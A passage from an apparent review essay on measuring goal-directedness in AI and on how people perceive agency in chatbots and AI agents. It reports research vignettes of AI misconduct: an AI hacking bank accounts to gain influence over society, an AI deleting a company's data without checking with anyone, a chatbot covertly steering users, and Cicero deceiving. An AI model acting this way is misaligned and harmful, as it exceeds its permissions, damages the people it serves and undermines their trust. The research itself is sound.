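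MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that behaviour is goal-directed instead of random. A choice among more options leaves room for more evidence, so a route planner that scores six times as high as a mouse isn't necessarily six times as goal-directed. As a share of the maximum possible score, the planner and the perfect mouse both get 100 per cent.

Either way, these narrow planners show strong goal-directedness, while people see rather little agency in programs of this kind. This counts against the idea that narrow planners fail to seem like agents because their behaviour has no goal. It fits the scope view better. Researchers could also use the measure to define "scope" more exactly, by calculating a system's score for many outcomes, such as who wins the game, how warm the room is and whether the machine stays switched on. A chess program would score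 zero for nearly all of them, while a dog would score above zero for a great many. But a dog also has a body, can die and has goals that nobody programmed, so its broader profile would not show that observers respond to breadth.

MacDermott and colleagues define goals over a system's surroundings and leave out its own actions, because otherwise everything would trivially maximise some utility function. For the same reason, they think measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would reveal little.

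MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made its moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for reaching the goal fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The experiments were small, and the researchers warn that the calculation may be impractical for complex systems.

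### Looking for goals inside the system

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a program works out its moves in noughts and crosses or looks them up in a table, at least until someone changes the rules. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* argues more strongly that inferring agency from behaviour is circular, because it defines agency by the behaviour that is supposed to be evidence for it. The paper proposes examining the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

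Engineers can easily find the goal inside a route planner because they know where it stores the destination. Nobody writes a goal into a neural network this way, so researchers train a smaller program, called a probe or classifier, to look for signs of one in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for signs that a system learned from sparse rewards. A reward is sparse if only a few situations earn anything, as when a chess player gets a point only for winning. Doing well then requires looking far ahead. They define a system's goal-directedness as the probability of its behaviour if the system is nearly optimal for a sparse reward, divided by the probability of the same behaviour if it is nearly optimal for an ordinary reward. A classifier estimates this ratio. If it starts from even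 odds and gives a probability of 0.8 that the reward was sparse, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

They then tried something similar with the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies to predict every piece of text in the answers to maths problems, and trained others sparsely, to predict only one randomly chosen piece in each answer. They trained a classifier to tell from a copy's activations which kind it was, and tested it on copies trained with a different set of maths problems. The classifier rated copies trained on one piece as the most likely to be sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten pieces and then those trained on all of them.

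So the classifier found a real difference that carried over to new material, but it is much less clear that the difference has to do with goals. Predicting one random word in an answer doesn't require looking ahead the way winning at chess does, and Xu and Rivera present the two tasks only as analogous. Their classifier may only detect how a model was trained.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text versions of small mazes towards a goal square, and trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. Its top prediction for the goal's position was off by less than two steps on average, even in the largest mazes.

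This allowed Arghal and colleagues to ask whether the model's mistakes made sense given its picture of the maze. On average, 57.9 per cent of its wrong moves would have been correct in the maze the probe reconstructed. A purely behavioural measure would count all of these moves against the model, even if they were sensible given an inaccurate picture of the maze. Some of the agreement may be luck, though, because in an open maze two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one.

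In another test, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. A score for reaching the goal square would count these moves only as errors, although they seem to be aimed at a different goal, the key.

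Finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze in which the goal, or the model itself, was somewhere else. If those activations controlled the model's moves, replacing them should have changed its course. The model changed course only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect.

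### Changing the goal and watching what happens

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions like this as the main test. The aim is to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information", whether they are simple physical systems, organisms or AI.

A thermostat shows how an intervention test could work. If someone turns its dial from 19 to 23 degrees, everything it does then serves the new temperature. A pendulum has no such setting, and its resting point changes only if someone changes the pendulum or its surroundings, so its apparent goal of reaching the lowest point isn't stored anywhere. But the route planner passes the test as easily as the thermostat, since overwriting its destination changes the whole route. The test could therefore show that a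 system has a goal, but it would not explain why people see so little agency in some systems that have one.

Interfering with a system's surroundings is often easier than interfering with its internal states. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores an AI system's sense of purpose from 0 to 4, partly by trying to distract or redirect it. A system that only reacts gets 0, one that can state its goal but is easy to redirect gets 1, and one that keeps its goal despite distractions gets 3. The top score requires "endogenous, self-directed agency across contexts". A route planner keeps its destination however many roads are closed, so it might reach 3, but it could never reach 4 because its goals come from drivers. The top score therefore depends on a particular answer to the dispute about whether an agent needs goals of its own, and more careful scoring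 can't settle that dispute.

### Whether any measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the model a researcher chose to describe it.

One of their examples removes the cheese from the mouse's grid. No strategy is then better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues gives every mouse a score of zero, which seems reasonable, since no mouse can affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in this case, which makes all behaviour equally directed towards the cheese.

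That reply is not very convincing, because a score of zero just means that this grid provides no evidence. Still, a mouse that spends all night searching for cheese that isn't there surely has a goal, and the measure misses it. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness. A researcher could put cheese in the grid and see what the mouse does, or use a probe like Arghal and colleagues' to find out where it expects the cheese to be.

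The harder problem is how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might also want the cheese only if it can eat it today. All these goals may predict the same path through the grid, and adding another condition always produces another possible goal. Similarly, a chess program's goal might be to win or to win within 60 moves.

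This philosophical puzzle also arose in the cliff experiment. When several squares counted as the goal, the agent always headed for the nearest ones. Its behaviour therefore gave stronger evidence for the goal of reaching those particular squares than for its actual goal of reaching any of the goal squares, so someone who knew only the scores would have picked the wrong goal.

More experiments can narrow down the possible goals. A researcher could block the nearest squares and see whether the agent goes to the others, or offer a chess program a choice between a certain win in 80 moves and a risky one in 50. No set of experiments will rule out every possible goal, but the same is true of observations and possible laws of physics, and few people conclude that physics is subjective. The comparison is imperfect because physicists largely agree on what to measure, while MacDermott and colleagues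 admit that their score depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in too many ways for it to leave a recognisable trace. This is a good reason to be cautious about raw weights, but Arghal and colleagues read a goal's position from activations, the values a network computes as it processes a particular maze. It is also debatable whether a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal.

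A further example adds a second mouse that wants the same cheese. One mouse may walk away from the cheese as a bluff, so an observer judging what it wants has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do. The calculation soon becomes impossibly large. This is a serious practical problem for anyone measuring AI systems that work with people or with each other, but a quantity can be hard to calculate and still be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

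Their case is strongest against the idea that each system has a single true score. The path between the magenta and green balloons was attributed to a device or an agent depending on whether the model allowed agents to change their minds. But a score that depends on a model doesn't depend on anyone's impression. The measured length of a coastline varies with the length of the ruler, but everyone who uses the same ruler should get about the same answer. Two researchers who agree on the variables and the possible goals will calculate the same score for a chess program, whether or not either thinks it is an agent. This is close to Dennett's position that people choose whether to take the intentional stance but not whether it works.

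Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply them only where they are suitable. Other practical measures don't require identifying a system's goals. *Math for AI safety*, which treats a precise definition of goals and beliefs as unfinished work, points to an AI system's time horizon, the hardest level of task at which it still succeeds about half the time. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for persistence or sensitivity to norms. They acknowledge that people's use of AI keeps changing, so a simulation of today's use may reveal little about how a system will behave later.

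## How people judge the agency of chatbots and AI agents

Translating a letter, playing chess and planning a journey used to take three separate programs, but one general-purpose AI system can now do all three. This change is close to a natural test of the scope view. If narrow planners fail to seem like agents only because they represent and affect so little of the world, AI systems should have seemed increasingly like agents as they represented and affected more of it.

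The scope of AI agents has grown. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The index reflects skill as well as scope, but a route planner could not attempt most of the projects.

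### Surveys repeated over time

The obvious test is to ask similar groups of people the same questions about agency every year. Nobody seems to have published such a series of surveys for 2024 to 2026. The closest surveys are mostly about whether AI is conscious or sentient, which is a different question.

In an early survey of 300 US residents by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, two-thirds thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024). That share would include anyone who thought ChatGPT was even very slightly conscious.

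The Sentience Institute, a US research group, has several times asked a stricter question, whether sentient AI already exists. In 2021, 18 per cent of 1,232 American adults said it did. The figure was about 20 per cent in 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*) and 17 per cent in late 2024 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The share hardly changed over a period in which ChatGPT appeared and hundreds of millions of people began using it. A broader index of how much mind people see in AI did rise between 2021 and 2023 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

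The late 2024 survey also compared two ways of recruiting people. Among 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website that many researchers use to find participants, only 11 per cent thought sentient AI existed. They also scored about five points lower than the other group on the index of mind perception, and differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not account for the gap. Several of the experiments below used Prolific, so their average ratings may be somewhat low, though comparisons between randomly assigned groups should be less affected.

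*From tools to thieves* (2025) tracked something closer to agency: the metaphors people used for AI over 12 months. These became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer. People more often compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. But the metaphors also implied 8 per cent less competence. If people had been responding to what AI could do, their impression of its competence should have risen too. The study came out in January 2025, before the large gains on the Remote Labor Index, so people may have responded differently since.

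Future surveys could easily track perceived agency separately from beliefs about consciousness. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, people rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, including planning, choosing and deciding, and separately on ten feelings, such as fear and relief. Repeating the first ten ratings each year would show whether perceived agency is rising.

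### Broad and narrow systems side by side

The survey by Ladak and colleagues included three chatbots of different breadth, all built on language models. ChatGPT can discuss almost anything, Wysa offers mental health support, and Replika provides companionship. People's agency ratings for the three did not differ significantly, even though the description of ChatGPT mentioned its "wide range of topics". They rated Cicero and AlphaZero, which only play games, higher in agency than all three chatbots.

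This result counts against a simple version of the scope view, on which ChatGPT should have come first. The descriptions people read may partly explain the result. They read that AlphaZero develops strategies and that Cicero negotiates and deceives, but that ChatGPT answers questions. ChatGPT's breadth was also limited to what it could talk about. AgentGPT, described as breaking goals into smaller tasks and carrying them out autonomously, scored somewhat higher than ChatGPT. The scope view fits these results better if scope means what a system can do rather than what it knows.

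Reading a two-sentence description of a system is also a poor substitute for using it. Ladak and colleagues mention earlier work by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT higher for both agency and feeling after seeing its replies to three short prompts. But contact does not always have this effect. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with a Replika companion called Jackie. Participants rated the agency of AI in general at an average of 4.24 out of 7 before the chat, and Jackie's at 3.92 afterwards. These ratings are of different things, so they can't show a fall, but the fluent conversation evidently did not persuade participants that they had met an unusually capable agent.

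### One model presented in different ways

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether the way a system is presented matters as well as its scope. They used three videos, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's three stances. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The second presented them as tools and explained what they are good for. The third presented them as potential companions with intentions. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how the models learn from data.

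In November 2024, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video attributed these capacities to the models more strongly than the other groups did. A second study with 604 people found the same thing nine months later, after the models had improved.

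The machine and tool videos changed some attitudes, such as how much people trusted the models' answers, but not beliefs about the models' mental capacities. This matters for the claim that a system stops seeming like an agent once people understand how it works, because a short explanation of the mechanism did not lower people's ratings below those of people who had seen no video. Five minutes may be too short, or the ratings may already have been too low to fall much.

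Wording alone seems to have much less effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human-like language had a negligible immediate effect on people's views of it, whereas reading about its risks did change them. The companion video, by contrast, told viewers that a language model could be a social partner. People may respond to such a claim but ignore a journalist's choice of verbs.

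### Warmth, competence and talk of a self

How a chatbot talks has also turned out to matter more, in some respects, than how good its answers are. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly students, each hold 18 short exchanges with a chatbot about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. The chatbots all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0, but different instructions varied how warm and competent they were for half of the participants, and how empathetic they were for the other half.

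Raising a chatbot's warmth from the lowest to the highest level increased ratings of its human-likeness by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, but it increased trust by 2.31 points, compared with 0.60 for warmth. Both kinds of empathy, recognising the user's feelings and seeming to share them, made the chatbot seem more human-like by between a third and half a point.

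The results of the chatbot experiment show that a chatbot can become much more useful to people without seeming any more like a person to them. They also suggest that AI can improve without seeming more like it has a mind. However, competence in this experiment meant giving better answers on one topic rather than handling more kinds of task. Seeming human is also different from seeming to be an agent, as the game against a supposed roulette wheel showed.

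Another cue is how a chatbot talks about itself. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion in a language model's dialogue had more effect on how conscious it seemed than apparent knowledge did. The same sign made the model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated autonomy from sentience, which stories about AI usually combine. In four experiments with 2,702 people in total, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it autonomous made it seem more sentient, and calling it sentient made it seem more autonomous, but the second effect was larger. So telling people that a system can feel may make them think it governs itself, even if they learn nothing new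 about what it can do. Of the three explanations of agency, perhaps only the missing-ingredient view would lead one to expect this, and only in its biological version, which holds that an agent must have something at stake.

### Who caused the harm

People also reveal how they see AI systems when something goes wrong. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts after an exchange with a user. In one version, the user tells it to make money by hacking the accounts. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and it chooses hacking. In the third, it chooses both the goal and the method, having decided that money would give it more influence over society. About 160 people each read one version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

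| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Letting the AI choose the method made a large difference to whether people saw it as an agent, and letting it choose the goal as well added almost nothing. Working out how to reach somebody else's goal was apparently enough, which counts against the idea that people treat a machine as an agent only if it has goals of its own.

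The first step in the table is hard to interpret because the AI starts choosing the method at the same point that the user stops asking for a crime. Some of the blame may have moved to the AI simply because the user had become innocent. According to Carro and Lagnado, the versions differ in the AI's autonomy, not in its generality or in how effectively it acts. So people's judgements changed although the AI's scope, in the usual sense, stayed the same. One could still say that an AI following exact orders has fewer options, which would make choosing a method a matter of scope, but this uses "scope" much more broadly than usual.

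Other versions of the story suggest that people do not see AI as equal to human agents. When the human and the AI swapped roles, people still judged the human to be more of a cause, even when both did the same thing. When the story mentioned the AI's developer, people saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but they held the AI as responsible as before. When the story divided the AI into a language model and a component that acts, people saw the acting component as more of a cause. This is one of the few hints that taking actions can affect people's judgments more than producing language does.

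People can blame a machine without seeing much agency in it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accident. Each judged two cases, and 36 per cent assigned some of the fault to the AI itself in at least one. The amount of fault they assigned to the AI was only weakly correlated with how much agency (0.12) or feeling (0.11) they saw in AI, and both correlations could be due to chance. However, they rated the agency of AI systems that people use every day, not the ones in the cases, which may have weakened the link.

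Two jurors read the same description of an AI system deleting a company's data but explained the deletion differently. One gave the system 65 per cent of the fault, treating the deletion as a careless decision because the system had not checked with anyone first. The other gave it 35 per cent and traced the deletion partly to how people had set up the system, since it could delete files only if the settings chosen by the company that deployed it allowed this.

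Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear any fault under the law. In 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, the jurors reassigned at least some of its share of the blame to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it.

### People who build their own companions

If a system seems like an agent only to people who don't understand it, the people who build it should be the least likely to see it that way. For *A Life of Its Own* (November 2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions. The women had started with general-purpose language models and added stored memories, tools, and timers that run the model when nobody has written to it.

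One user had mentioned in passing to her AI companion that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a later scheduled wake-up, the companion looked up the school's website without being asked, and she was deeply moved. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered this, she said no. She explained that "Waking him up was programmed", but that he had decided at that moment what he wanted to do. She also worked hard to connect an email tool so that the companion could write to pen pals in private.

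Another woman said she knew that AI has no consciousness, yet felt she was dealing with a being with a soul. A third built her companion a file for wishes it might never be able to fulfil. These women did not mistake their companions for people and could describe the timers and prompts they had set up, but they still felt that somebody was on the other side.

For at least some people, understanding the mechanism does not remove the impression of agency. The women understood the parts they had built, but not why the model, once activated, chose the school over everything else in its memory. Even the engineers who train language models usually cannot trace a choice like that. Feng and colleagues observe that people saw autonomy precisely where the set-up left the model a decision, which is also where the builder's understanding ended. This is consistent with a narrower claim, that agency is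 whatever remains unexplained.

But ignorance can't fully explain her reaction. If the companion had opened a random web page, its choice would have been even harder to predict, and she would hardly have felt that it had been paying attention. The search moved her because it made sense given what she had said. Dennett thinks we pick out this kind of pattern when we take the intentional stance.

In a month-long study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted with "Day", a companion chatbot that followed a hidden strategy in each conversation. Persistent questions about feelings made Day seem more intentional, and when it said it was bored and changed the subject, people felt it was deliberately taking over. One participant said it had a mind of its own. At the end, the researchers revealed Day's instructions and the profile it had kept of each person.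 Some participants felt empowered by this, while others were disenchanted by seeing how Day was controlled.

The two studies may differ because, as the image of a puppet suggests, an explanation weakens the impression of agency mostly when it reveals that another agent made the decisions. The disenchanted participants had learned both how Day worked and that other people had chosen what it would try to do. This is closer to finding out that a hidden experimenter controls a robot, which sharply lowered the robot's perceived agency, than to learning how a language model produces text. The women with companions had written the instructions themselves, often to leave the companion free.

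Neither study can show how common these reactions are. All ten women came from one social media platform, and nine were in romantic relationships with their companions. Anyone who built a companion and then found it less compelling would probably have stopped using it and so would not have been interviewed. Six of the women had no programming experience before they started, and professional engineers might have answered differently.

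### What else changed as scope grew

General-purpose AI is a poor test of the scope view because the systems that took on more kinds of work also changed in other ways. They became fluent in conversation, and many remember earlier exchanges, have a name and a manner of speaking, and refer to themselves as "I". If AI agents now seem more like agents than route planners do, any of these changes could be the reason.

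Language alone strongly affects how people judge a system's agency. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this effect to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". Until recently, only people produced long, relevant and original sentences, so readers tend to perceive a mind behind such sentences even when they know a computer wrote them. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, had almost no scope, yet its users credited it with understanding and empathy.

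Freire and colleagues also discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who hold that the impression soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with today's language models. If that is right, language could create the impression and breadth of scope could sustain it. A narrow chatbot's limits become obvious as soon as someone changes the subject, but a broad one can follow. Experiments with short descriptions or brief chats would not detect this effect, because they end before a narrow system has had much chance to fail.

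Programs that work in similar ways can also present their activity to users very differently. As well as interviewing users, Feng and colleagues examined the code of 12 open-source projects and compared four companions with four assistants. Both kinds may run the model while the user is away. In that time, an assistant called Sentient merges duplicate records and resolves contradictions in its notes. A companion called pulse lets the model choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting, and saves a note even if the model rests. It can later tell the user how it spent the time. Pulse might therefore seem more like somebody with a life of their own, even if its scope is no broader than Sentient's. This is a guess, since the researchers read the code without running it, but it illustrates how a persona could change users' impressions without a change in scope.

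An experiment could separate these influences by testing four versions of one AI agent. Each version would do either one type of job or many, and would either chat with users as a named character or return the finished work without conversation. If scope matters more, the silent version that does many jobs should seem more like an agent than the chatty version that does one, and if language and persona matter more, the chatty version should. Nobody appears to have run this comparison. The equal scores of ChatGPT, Wysa and Replika are only weak evidence of what it would show, because all three could talk and none could do much else.

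### Agency without feeling

People usually judge an AI system's agency separately from its capacity for experience, though many arguments about whether people "see a mind" in AI conflate the two. Freire and colleagues point out that crediting a system with agency doesn't imply that it has experiences or a welfare of its own. In Banks and Li's study, Jackie scored only 2.29 out of 7 for experience, well below its score for agency. Nguyen and colleagues found that 66 per cent of their jurors gave the AI systems they use every day the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, people thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling as a rock, though they saw far more agency in it.

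Of the 14 AI systems in that survey, Jennie, a robot puppy that responds to touch, ranked highest for experience and lowest for agency. The ranking for moral responsibility differed from both. People held a self-driving Tesla more responsible for harm than any other AI system in the survey, including Cicero, and about as responsible as a chimpanzee.

People do not completely separate agency from feeling when they judge an AI, as the experiments that described an AI as autonomous or sentient show. The separation may be weakest among people who live with an AI companion for months. The woman who felt that her companion had a soul was thinking of more than its ability to plan. For most people, though, an AI agent that books flights, writes software and argues its case can seem to want things done without seeming to feel anything about them.
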